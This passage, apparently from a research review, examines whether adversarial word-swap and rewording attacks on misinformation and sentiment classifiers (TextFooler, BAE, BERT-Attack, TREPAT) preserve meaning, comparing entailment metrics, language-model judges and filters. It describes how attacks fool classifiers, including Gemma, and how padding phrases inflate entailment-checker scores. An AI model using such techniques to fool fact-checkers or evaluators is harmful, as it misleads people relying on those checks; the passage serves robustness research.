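These are the labels for the tweet about the hikers, worked out by hand on the assumption that both versions describe the same event:

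| Swap | Original to altered | Altered to original |
|---|---|---|
| police → officers | entailment | entailment, or neutral on a strict reading |
| north → south | contradiction | contradiction |
| alive → dead | contradiction | contradiction |
| found → find | entailment, after repair | entailment, after repair |

In principle, the test distinguishes a near-synonym from a word that reverses the meaning, which edit distance cannot do. A researcher has to decide whether the slight vagueness of "officers" counts as a change in meaning.

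The contradictions depend on assuming that both sentences describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence saying that a boat sank in the Pacific Ocean and another saying that a boat sank in the Atlantic. Both can be true if there were two boats. Likewise, rescuers could have found three hikers north of the fire line and three others south of it. Strictly, the contradiction between "alive" and "dead" depends on the same assumption.

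Assuming that two sentences describe the same event can turn unrelated sentences into contradictions. As Bowman and colleagues point out, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" would then contradict "I had a sandwich for lunch today". Photo captions largely avoid the problem because both sentences describe one scene. The researchers who built the later MNLI collection expected more trouble with abstract writing such as government documents, but *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) reports that annotators still agreed well.

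The assumption is reasonable for an altered tweet, which is meant to be a version of the original. The two-way test rejects "south" even without the assumption, because a neutral label also fails the test. The assumption matters when researchers want to count changed facts, such as "dead" contradicting "alive", separately from lost details, such as a tweet made vaguer by deleting "alive".

### Turning entailment into a score

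Chen and Eger (2023), in *MENLI*, proposed scoring translations and summaries with entailment models. They argue that similarity is the wrong standard, because "5 Ukrainian soldiers wounded in Russia" is very similar to "50000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine" but would be a bad translation of it.

An entailment model gives each label a probability. Chen and Eger tried 15 ways of combining these probabilities and directions. For translations they settled on the average probability of entailment, e, in the two directions:

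N = (e(x → x*) + e(x* → x)) / 2

This is more lenient than the two-way test. If e were 1 in one direction and 0 in the other, as it might be for "some" and "many", N would be 0.5. Taking the lower of the two values instead would require entailment both ways.

To test the metrics, Chen and Eger paired each reference sentence with a faithful paraphrase in different words and a near-copy with a planted error. A good metric should score the paraphrase higher. On errors of meaning in translations, the two entailment metrics did so about 92% of the time, compared with 79.8% for BLEURT, 60.9% for BERTScore and 27.2% for a version of BLEU. BLEU did worse than guessing because the near-copy shares more words with the reference.

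The design deliberately makes the task hard for similarity scores. Entailment's advantage over them might be smaller in word-swap attacks, because a synonym and an opposite both leave the rest of the text unchanged.

Entailment metrics were worse at predicting general translation quality. Their correlation with human ratings of individual sentences was about 0.45, compared with 0.71 for BLEURT. Chen and Eger therefore combined the two kinds of metric:

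C = w · N + (1 − w) · M

M is the similarity metric, w is the weight of the entailment score, and both scores are first rescaled to between 0 and 1.

One of their examples shows why a small weight can be enough. A sentence says that air pollution kills 1.3 million people each year. BLEURT gave 0.682 to a paraphrase with "one point three million" and 0.767 to a version with 6.9 million. The entailment scores were 0.783 and 0.000. With w = 0.2, and leaving out the rescaling, the combined scores are

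- correct paraphrase: 0.2 × 0.783 + 0.8 × 0.682 = 0.70
- wrong number: 0.2 × 0.000 + 0.8 × 0.767 = 0.61

The paraphrase now wins because the entailment scores are so far apart.

The abstract reports gains of 15% to 30% in robustness to planted errors and 5% to 30% in quality, measured by agreement with human ratings. The gains were smallest for translation, where a weight of 0.2 to 0.3 raised robustness by 14% to 16% and quality by 5% to 6% on average. They were largest for summaries, where the best weight was 0.8 and both gains were about 25% to 30%. BLEURT, the metric in BODEGA, benefited less. At a weight of 0.2, it became more robust but agreed less with human ratings of translations.

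Chen and Eger's planted errors cover only some of the changes that matter in news. Their number test left out dates, so it doesn't cover a swap between 1986 and 1987. They replaced nouns, verbs and adjectives with random words instead of opposites. The entailment metrics mostly did no better than chance on spelling and grammar errors, so a sentence like "Three hikers find alive" would need a separate check.

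### Words that entailment models misjudge

Older entailment models did poorly on the kind of edit that a word-swap attack makes. In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) took sentences from SNLI's training data and paired each with a copy in which they had replaced one word or short phrase, such as "saxophone" with "electric guitar". Three models that scored 85% to 88% on SNLI's test set got only 52% to 66% of the 8,193 new pairs right. The researchers estimate that people would get 94% right.

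The table shows selected categories. The last column shows results for a simple rule that looks up the two words in WordNet and predicts a contradiction if they are antonyms or belong to the same narrow category.

| Kind of swap | Example | Three entailment models | WordNet rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | loves, dislikes | 42–70% | 95.5% |
| Numbers | five, seven | 53–76% | 98.6% |
| Countries | Mexico, Peru | 15–66% | 100% |
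| Ordinals | fifth, 16th | 2–21% | 40.7% |
| Synonyms | happy, joyful | 86–99.7% | 70.5% |

Glockner and colleagues attribute the models' good results on synonyms to the words shared by the two sentences. A model that predicts entailment whenever two sentences look alike will be right about synonyms but wrong about almost everything else in the table. If used as a filter, it would let most changed facts through.

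One model, which kept its word vectors fixed during training, recognised fewer contradictions when the two swapped words had closer vectors. It recognised 46.2% when their cosine similarity was between 0.5 and 0.6, but only 20.2% when it was above 0.9. This is a problem for a filter, because attacks that use word vectors replace words with near neighbours.

The success of the WordNet rule suggests a simple addition to such filters, since WordNet's categories can identify many sister terms. But the rule ignores context, and Glockner and colleagues had chosen country pairs and other swaps to be mutually exclusive.

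Entailment models have improved since then. Chen and Eger used one based on RoBERTa and one based on a related model, DeBERTa. The RoBERTa model had extra training on deliberately difficult pairs. In the translation tests, both models' detection rates for wrong names, wrong numbers and negations were mostly above 90%. Glockner and colleagues used different sentences and scoring, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't show how much the models have improved. The figures also don't show how well the newer models handle antonyms.

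Models can still wrongly classify two sentences as similar in meaning because they share words. In an example from *Language Models for Lexical Inference in Context* (2021), an entailment model predicted that "Ford awarded him the medal" entails "Ford was awarded a medal".

Small entailment models can struggle when text is heavily reworded. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a company preprint by Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), compared one such model with a language-model judge. When answers stayed close to their source, the small model found 92.7% of the errors and the judge found 91.5%, and the small model raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries that paraphrased the source, the small model was barely better than chance. Word-swapped tweets should be easier for it because they stay close to the original.

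An attack could also exploit an entailment filter, as Morris's antonym search exploited a sentence encoder. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which adding empty phrases such as "the document discusses" raised the scores that entailment-based checkers gave.

### Comparing names, numbers and answers

A more direct method is to extract the names, places, dates, numbers and negations from both texts and require them to match. This is how a simple version would handle some examples from earlier sections:

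| Change | Do the extracted facts match? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 → 1987 | no | correct rejection |
| Singapore → Malaysia | no | correct rejection |
| "did not have" → "did include" | no | correct rejection |
| "in 2001" → "4 years before 2005" | no | false alarm |
| alive → dead | yes | missed reversal |
| athlete → maid | yes | missed change |

The method compares only the names and numbers on its lists. These leave out "alive" and "dead", which are adjectives, and "athlete", which is an occupation. It would catch a swap of "north" and "south" only if the program treats compass directions as places. It also misses swapped roles, since a report in which a gangster shoots a policeman contains the same people as one in which the policeman shoots the gangster.

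Asking the same questions of both texts covers more kinds of change. Gharsallah and colleagues describe a version in which one model writes questions based on a summary, another answers them from the source document, and the program compares the answers. For the tweet, "In what condition were the hikers?" would expose the reversal and "Where were they?" the changed place.

Comparing answers by shared words can undo this advantage. "North of the fire line" and "south of the fire line" share four of their five words, an overlap of 0.8, while "police" and "officers" have an overlap of 0. The wrong place would score much higher than the harmless synonym. An entailment model or a language model could compare the answers instead, but no comparison helps if the program never generates the relevant question.

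Gharsallah and colleagues also summarise TRUE, an earlier comparison across 11 annotated datasets. Entailment and question-based methods did best there, well ahead of BERTScore, and each caught errors that the other missed.

Another approach splits a text into claims and checks each one. The tweet might become four claims: that rescuers found three hikers, that the hikers were alive, that they were north of the fire line, and that police are the source. Swapping in "dead" makes the second claim false. The average score would still be 0.75, so a test of meaning preservation should require all four claims to hold.

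Gharsallah and colleagues tested claim splitting on answers to 100 questions. A program paraphrased each correct answer and then made four progressively worse versions. In one example, the date of the Declaration of Independence changed from July 4, 1776 to August 5, 1776, and then to 1781. The table shows how strongly the scores fell as the planted errors increased, with −1 as a perfect result.

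| Method | Correlation with planted errors |
|---|---|
| Six language models as direct judges | −0.62 to −0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 as a direct judge | −0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 splits claims, an entailment model checks them | −0.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini splits and checks claims | −0.87 |

The two Llama rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same language model, which does better when it only has to split the text. But the judges are fairly old, and most are small. The correlations also measure how sensitive the scores are to growing damage, which isn't the same as catching one wrong word, and no humans rated the scores.

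### Language models as judges

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, gave ChatGPT the same rating task as three certified English teachers. The texts were short news items from AG News that TextFooler, PWWS and BAE had altered to fool a BERT classifier, with 100 pairs of original and altered items for each attack. The raters used a scale from 1 to 5 to score fluency and to say how far they agreed that the second item preserved the meaning of the first.

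| Attack | Fluency, teachers | Fluency, ChatGPT | Meaning, teachers | Meaning, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.55 | 4.32 | – | 5.00 |
| TextFooler | 2.17 | 2.12 | 1.88 | 2.06 |
| PWWS | 2.16 | 2.42 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| BAE | 3.01 | 3.71 | 3.02 | 3.71 |

The 5.00 comes from a check in which ChatGPT compared identical items. Like the teachers' ratings, ChatGPT's ratings showed that the attacks do serious damage and that BAE does the least. Its ratings for meaning were more lenient than the teachers' for every attack, by 0.18 points for TextFooler, 0.64 for PWWS and 0.69 for BAE. The teachers saw the changed words in bold, while ChatGPT received plain text, which might explain part of the difference.

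BAE's first place conflicts with the surveys by Hauser and colleagues and by Dyrmishi and colleagues, where it came last or joint last for preserving meaning. Hauser and colleagues had people rate single swaps. If BAE changed fewer words per item, its whole items could look better even though each swap was worse.

Chiang and Lee don't report item-by-item agreement for this task, so we can't tell from the averages whether ChatGPT and the teachers objected to the same items. In a separate experiment with short stories, they compared the teachers' ratings with those of another OpenAI model. The rank correlations across individual stories ranged from 0.12 to 0.43, depending on which quality was rated.

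A general question about meaning can leave some cases unclear, such as this pair from the teachers' form. The original says that the phone company Alltel "buys" properties from its rival Cingular, and the altered version says that it "uses" them. The swap removes the purchase, which is the news, but a comparison of names and numbers would pass it because the companies and the price are unchanged.

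Newer prompts are more specific. The judge in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) accepts a reworded question only if the two versions entail each other and have the same correct answer (the label).

### How judges handle small changes

Language-model judges tend to accept too many slight rewordings. *SECA* (2025) compares a language model's verdicts on reworded exam questions with those of two people. The model accepted every rewording that either person accepted, but one person rejected 22.6% of the rewordings the model accepted, and the other rejected 32.3%. These rates are rough, since they are consistent with a sample of only 52 pairs.

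*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tests judges on planted errors. The judges accepted between 52% and 88% of edits that changed a minor fact. Not all of these acceptances were mistakes, because the judges' instructions allowed minor changes of meaning and some of the planted changes were trivial. Instructions for news claims would have to be stricter, because a judge may accept a wrong year as a minor change.

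Requiring two judges to agree raised the share of good edits from 83% overall to 94% among those accepted, in a test on texts that already had human labels. The pair rejected 84% of the failed edits, but also half of the good ones.

The result would be much worse on typical word-swap attacks, which rarely preserve meaning. In the 2024 contest, readers found that only about 10% of the leading teams' altered texts kept their meaning. Among 100 such texts, the two judges would accept 5 of the 10 good ones and about 14 of the 90 bad ones if their error rates stayed the same, so only about a quarter of the accepted texts would be valid.

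Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured both kinds of error in seven judges that had to decide whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. S is the share of harmless edits after which a judge keeps its verdict, and R is the share of meaningful edits after which it changes its verdict. People decided which edits were meaningful. A judge that always gives the same answer has S = 1 and R = 0, so a high S alone doesn't show that a judge is good.

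At a comparable level of stability, the judges kept their verdicts when only the style changed (average S = 0.945), but they also kept about two thirds of them when the claim itself changed (average R = 0.319). They were better at noticing when a claim had been broadened to cover more cases than when it had been made more certain, as when "may improve" becomes "improves". The edits didn't involve names or numbers, so R = 0.319 doesn't show how well the judges would detect a false date.

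Language-model judges can also miss lost attribution. *FACTWASH* (2026) examines how hearsay can turn into fact when an AI system rewrites what it has read and stores the result as notes. A human labeller flagged 20 real notes as misleading, and a language-model judge missed 14 of them. Its explanations show that it checked whether the core fact had survived. A judge like this might accept the hikers tweet with "police say" removed. A stronger model did better but still fell short of the human labeller, and a different prompt might help further.

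Language-model judges are also more accurate when they are given the original text. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, three judges did only slightly better than chance without the source (56.5% to 58.7% accuracy, with good and bad items weighted equally). With the source, they reached 77.5% to 79.5%. The cheapest judge with the source did better than the most expensive one without it. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each reported error also cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

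### Measures and kinds of drift

The table compares these measures with the filters and scores from earlier sections. A dash means the evidence discussed so far doesn't settle the case, though other studies may have tested it.

| Measure | Opposite | Negation | Changed name or number | Wrong verb form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted word vectors | catch listed pairs | – | miss Singapore → Malaysia | poor |
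| Sentence encoders | poor | mixed | poor | – |
| Character similarity | misses | misses | misses | misses |
| BERTScore and BLEURT | – | most such metrics do worse than entailment models | often miss | among the easiest errors for most such metrics |
| Entailment models | older ones caught 42–70% | catch most | catch most, dates untested | near chance on grammar |
| Matching names, numbers and negations | misses | catches | catches | misses |
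| Comparing answers | catches, if asked | – | catches, if asked | – |
| Language-model judges | – | – | often accept minor changes | – |

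## How much of the attack is left when the meaning must be kept?

How often the attack still works depends on how researchers enforce the rule that the meaning must be kept. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's filters, its success rate fell from around 90% to between 5% and 15%. When Herel and colleagues instead gave TextFooler a better sentence encoder, it changed the classifier's answer on 31% to 61% of texts in ways that readers accepted.

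### Stricter thresholds

Morris and colleagues used human judgments to set the similarity thresholds. They first showed people pairs of words without a sentence and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves meaning, then chose a minimum word cosine of 0.90 from the answers. Next, they generated altered texts at five sentence thresholds between 0.95 and 0.99, and ten people rated each of 100 texts per threshold. The average rating reached "Agree" at 0.98. This test used a BERT sentence encoder trained on human similarity ratings, so 0.98 isn't directly comparable with TextFooler's original USE threshold of 0.878.

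TextFooler-Adj combines these thresholds with LanguageTool. The table shows success rates against BERT, including runs with one filter switched off.

| Texts | TextFooler | TextFooler-Adj | Adj without word filter | Adj without sentence filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (long) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% |
| Film reviews (short) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% |
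| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% |

The word filter does most of the work. Switching off the grammar checker raised success by less than two points.

On the three sets of reviews, the surviving texts had higher average ratings for preserved meaning, up from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18 out of 5. Because these are averages, some of the surviving texts may still have changed in meaning.

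In a random sample of ten short film reviews, TextFooler changed BERT's classification of nine, and the stricter TextFooler-Adj changed one. In that review, TextFooler replaced "some clever bits" with "some clever smithereens", while TextFooler-Adj wrote "some clever traits". Most of the eight attacks that worked only with TextFooler did not keep the review's meaning, but one seems to have nearly kept it. It changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", and BERT's classification went from negative with 99.1% confidence to positive with 86.6% confidence.

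Hauser and colleagues object that such high thresholds discard swaps that readers accept. Their own raters approved some swaps with lower similarity scores. The word threshold also favours other forms of the same word, so TextFooler-Adj has few real synonyms left to try, which partly explains its low success rate.

Hauser and colleagues tried milder thresholds and also corrected a flaw in TextFooler, which, like the original BAE, compared each new version only with the previous one. The table shows success rates against BERT when the sentence filter compares every new version with the original text.

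| Minimum word cosine | Minimum sentence cosine (USE) | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 88.79% | 91.40% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 24.95% | 49.22% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.52% | 42.59% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.63% | 25.18% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.51% | 11.09% |

With the flaw, TextFooler succeeded on 84.99% of the AG News items and 90.47% of the Yelp reviews, barely less than with no sentence filter. The second row uses TextFooler's official thresholds, so correcting the comparison alone removed most of its success on AG News. Nobody rated the finished texts at each of these settings, so we can't tell from the table how many of the remaining successes were valid.

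### Training on odd words

Hauser and colleagues also tested whether BERT could learn to cope with the attacks' vocabulary. Their defence has two steps.

During training, a program finds the 40% of words in each text that matter most to the classifier. It replaces each one with a random word whose counter-fitted vector has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original word's vector, favoring less similar words. The classifier trains on both the original and the altered text, with the same label.

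For each new text, the program makes eight copies and replaces 40% of the words in each with random neighbours. It then adds up the classifier's scores for each class across the copies and chooses the class with the highest total.

On AG News, the training step cut TextFooler's success rate from 84.99% to 52.37%, and the vote then cut it to 3.93%. On Yelp, the same steps cut it from 90.47% to 29.79% and then to 4.37%. The success rates of PWWS and BERT-Attack also ended below 5%, but Hauser and colleagues had first added a word filter to both attacks. On AG News, the filter alone reduced PWWS's success rate from 64.95% to 16.38%. Accuracy on unaltered texts fell by less than one percentage point.

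The training step used random replacements that no attack had selected, yet it prevented more than a third of TextFooler's successes on AG News and two thirds on Yelp. Much of BERT's apparent weakness therefore came from unfamiliar input. Word counts support this. The words TextFooler removed from AG News items appeared a median of 736 times in the training data, while the words it inserted appeared a median of 18 times. For BERT-Attack, the medians were 585 and 344, so rare words can't explain its success. Hauser and colleagues suggest that its looser filters let it find effective words among those already common in the training data.

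The figure of under 5% needs more caution because Hauser and colleagues ran the attacks against the classifier without the vote, then checked whether the vote restored the right answer. A real attacker would face the whole system and could keep searching until the vote changed too. The team expects this to be difficult, because random replacements make it harder to tell which words matter, but did not test it.

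The defence is also poorly suited to fact-checking. Random neighbours can include a different country or year, but training keeps the old label. Like other adversarial training, the defence could therefore teach a fact-checker to ignore changes of fact.

### A filter that recognises opposites

Some word swaps keep the meaning and still change the classifier's output. BERT-Attack succeeded by changing only "homes" to "houses" in the propaganda sentence about Puerto Rico. TextFooler-Adj changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", which switched BERT's label from negative to positive.

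Herel and colleagues tried to find more such cases by replacing the sentence encoder. They argue that USE and BERTScore rate opposites as similar because the underlying models learned mostly from context. Their encoder averages the sentence vectors of seven small classifiers trained on labelled data, including entailment pairs, emotions and reviews. Training a classifier to separate good reviews from bad ones should push "good" and "bad" far apart. For "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad", USE gave a similarity of 0.90 and the new encoder gave 0.63.

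The table shows the results of using it as the filter in TextFooler and in the stricter TextFooler-Adj. Both attacks targeted versions of RoBERTa. Columns marked "valid" give the valid success rate.

| Texts | TextFooler with USE: valid | TextFooler with new encoder: all successes | TextFooler with new encoder: valid | Adj with new encoder: all successes | Adj with new encoder: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
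| Offensive tweets | 20.4% | 68.3% | 30.7% | 11.7% | 9.1% |
| Hate speech tweets | 27.0% | 65.6% | 45.9% | 10.8% | 9.8% |
| Film reviews (short) | 41.5% | 89.0% | 61.4% | 12.6% | 11.8% |
| Yelp reviews | 7.2% | 87.4% | 36.7% | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Compared with USE, the new encoder lowered TextFooler's ordinary success rate by only 3 to 7 points but raised the valid rate by 10 to 30 points. Many of these texts evidently had faithful rewordings that fooled the classifier, but with USE the attack stopped at an unfaithful one before finding them.

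The filter still lets through many bad texts. On Yelp, readers rejected more than half of the successful attacks. TextFooler-Adj produced cleaner output, and readers accepted over 90% of its successful attacks on short film reviews. But it found only about a fifth as many valid attacks there as TextFooler did with the same encoder. This drop is the best evidence for the objection that strict thresholds throw away good examples.

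These readers applied a fairly easy test of "similar meaning", so a stricter question would lower all the valid rates. The encoder may also work better on these texts than on news. Its training included Yelp reviews and other sentiment data, which do little to train it to separate "north" from "south". Herel and colleagues didn't test it on factual claims.

### Rephrasing with a language model

Another way to get more faithful examples is to have a language model rephrase the text. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) compares one such attack, TREPAT, with word-swapping attacks on BODEGA's four tasks.

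Two linguists judged 350 cases in which both TREPAT and the best word-swapping attack had changed the classifier's answer. They saw the original and the two altered versions, without knowing which attack had produced which, and chose which version better preserved the meaning and which sounded more natural. The table shows how often they preferred TREPAT when they had a preference.

| Task | Better meaning | More natural |
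|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 64% | 53% |
| Fact-checking | 66% | 40% |
| Rumours | 69% | 52% |
| Partisan news | 75% | 59% |

In one propaganda sentence, TREPAT changed "verified facts" to "confirmed data", while BERT-Attack replaced the newspaper name "Guardian" with "forward". TREPAT's fact-checking texts sounded less natural than those of competing methods, partly because they sometimes repeated information.

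The preference for TREPAT on meaning is consistent, but the judgments were difficult. When both linguists judged a case and had a clear preference, they agreed 75% of the time on meaning and 63% on naturalness, where guessing would give about 50%. The results for rumours and partisan news also come from only 41 and 44 cases, respectively.

These percentages are not valid success rates, because a text can preserve meaning better than its rival and still get the year wrong. In the 2024 contest, readers found the meaning intact in at most 14% of the texts from teams that only swapped words, so it may be easy to preserve meaning better than a word-swapping attack does.

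### Are larger models safer?

Attacks that reword a text can succeed more often against a larger language model than against a smaller one. Przybyła and colleagues used BODEGA to test BERT and two versions of Gemma, a generative model from Google, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. They report in their abstract that attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT.

That figure comes from one of eight comparisons. The table gives the BODEGA score of the best attack on each classifier, so a higher score means a more vulnerable classifier. The targeted version of the test runs the attack on only some of the texts.

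| Task | BERT, untargeted | Gemma 7B, untargeted | BERT, targeted | Gemma 7B, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Fact-checking | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

The 27% is the relative difference between scores of 0.41 and 0.52 in targeted fact-checking. Gemma has the higher score in five of the eight comparisons, some of them very close. On partisan news, Gemma was clearly harder to attack than BERT, and its targeted score was 46% lower.

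Examples that don't preserve the original meaning greatly weaken the 27% figure, because it comes from fact-checking, the task in which a changed fact most directly changes the correct answer. Gemma was more accurate than BERT on unaltered texts, with an F1 score of 0.97 compared with 0.94. If Gemma also detected more changed names and dates, it would be correct to change its verdicts, but doing so would raise its vulnerability score.

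A small difference in validity could reverse the order. Suppose readers accepted 14% of the successful attacks on BERT and 10% of those on Gemma. Multiplying the scores by these shares gives 0.057 for BERT and 0.052 for Gemma. Nobody knows the real shares, because the manual analysis in BODEGA covered only attacks on the small BiLSTM network.

The models differed in training as well as size. To save computing power, Przybyła and colleagues updated only a small set of added parameters in Gemma, at reduced numerical precision, while they trained BERT in the ordinary way. The results don't support the assumption that larger models are safer, but they don't establish that larger models are more vulnerable to faithful rewording either.

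*The Facade of Truth* (2026) reports a clearer disadvantage for larger models, but under a different kind of attack. When language models received deceptive evidence for a false claim, a model with 72 billion parameters gave the claim belief scores 4.8% higher on average than a version with 32 billion. The larger model may make more use of whatever evidence it receives. We can infer little from this about how it would react to "officers" in place of "police".

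### Robust, or just not tested?

A low valid success rate can mean either that a classifier is robust to faithful rewording or that the attack tried few faithful rewordings, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

An attack tries only some of the possible faithful rewordings of a text, so when it fails, an untried one might still have worked. When it succeeds with an unfaithful rewording, the search usually stops, even if a faithful one would also have worked. The valid success rate is therefore a lower bound on the share of texts for which some faithful rewording changes the classifier's answer, apart from sampling error and mistakes by the readers.

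The lower bound can be far too low. On short film reviews, it was 12% with TextFooler-Adj and 61% with TextFooler, with the same classifier, encoder and question for readers. In the 2024 contest, teams that changed characters had far higher valid success rates than teams that only swapped words, so testing with word swaps alone might have made the fact-checker look robust.

*destroR* describes a similar case in Bangla. One of its word-swapping attacks hardly ever succeeded because the attack's language model rarely produced words that both kept the meaning and changed the label, so the result mainly reflects the candidate words available to the attack.

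For the same reason, the title *BERT is Robust!* claims more than the evidence shows. Hauser and colleagues make a strong case that the four attacks overstated BERT's weakness, but they didn't show that BERT withstands most faithful rewordings. Showing that would require a test made up of such rewordings.

Current language models can supply many of the texts for such a test. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), people checked paraphrases that ChatGPT and DeepSeek wrote to audit other language models. Only 62% of DeepSeek's synonym substitutions were valid, but 98% of the inputs received at least one valid version because the model wrote several for each. Researchers could therefore discard the invalid versions and still have a text to test for nearly every input.

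*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) studies classifiers that separate truthful from deceptive statements. People and language models reworded the statements to change the classifier's answer, and participants then rated how realistically each statement followed from a summary. The researchers excluded the 70 lowest-rated human rewordings, about 24% of the human total, and none of the models' rewordings. They then measured the classifier's performance on the remaining 501 attacks.

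Other recent studies include human checks of fluency, topic or detectability rather than of whether the facts were kept. In *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), six leading language models rewrote texts to fool detectors of machine-written text. Depending on the method, 42.3% to 78.2% of the rewrites fooled at least one detector, and three annotators judged at least 92% of a sample of 300 to be fluent and "topically faithful". A tweet that reports the hikers dead is also on topic, even though its facts have changed. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested language models that review scientific papers. People found its synonym swaps hard to detect, but a wrong number can be just as hard to notice.

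None of these four studies gives a valid success rate for attacks on a current language model that checks news claims. Measuring one would require readers to confirm that each altered claim still states the same facts before the model's new answer counts as a mistake.
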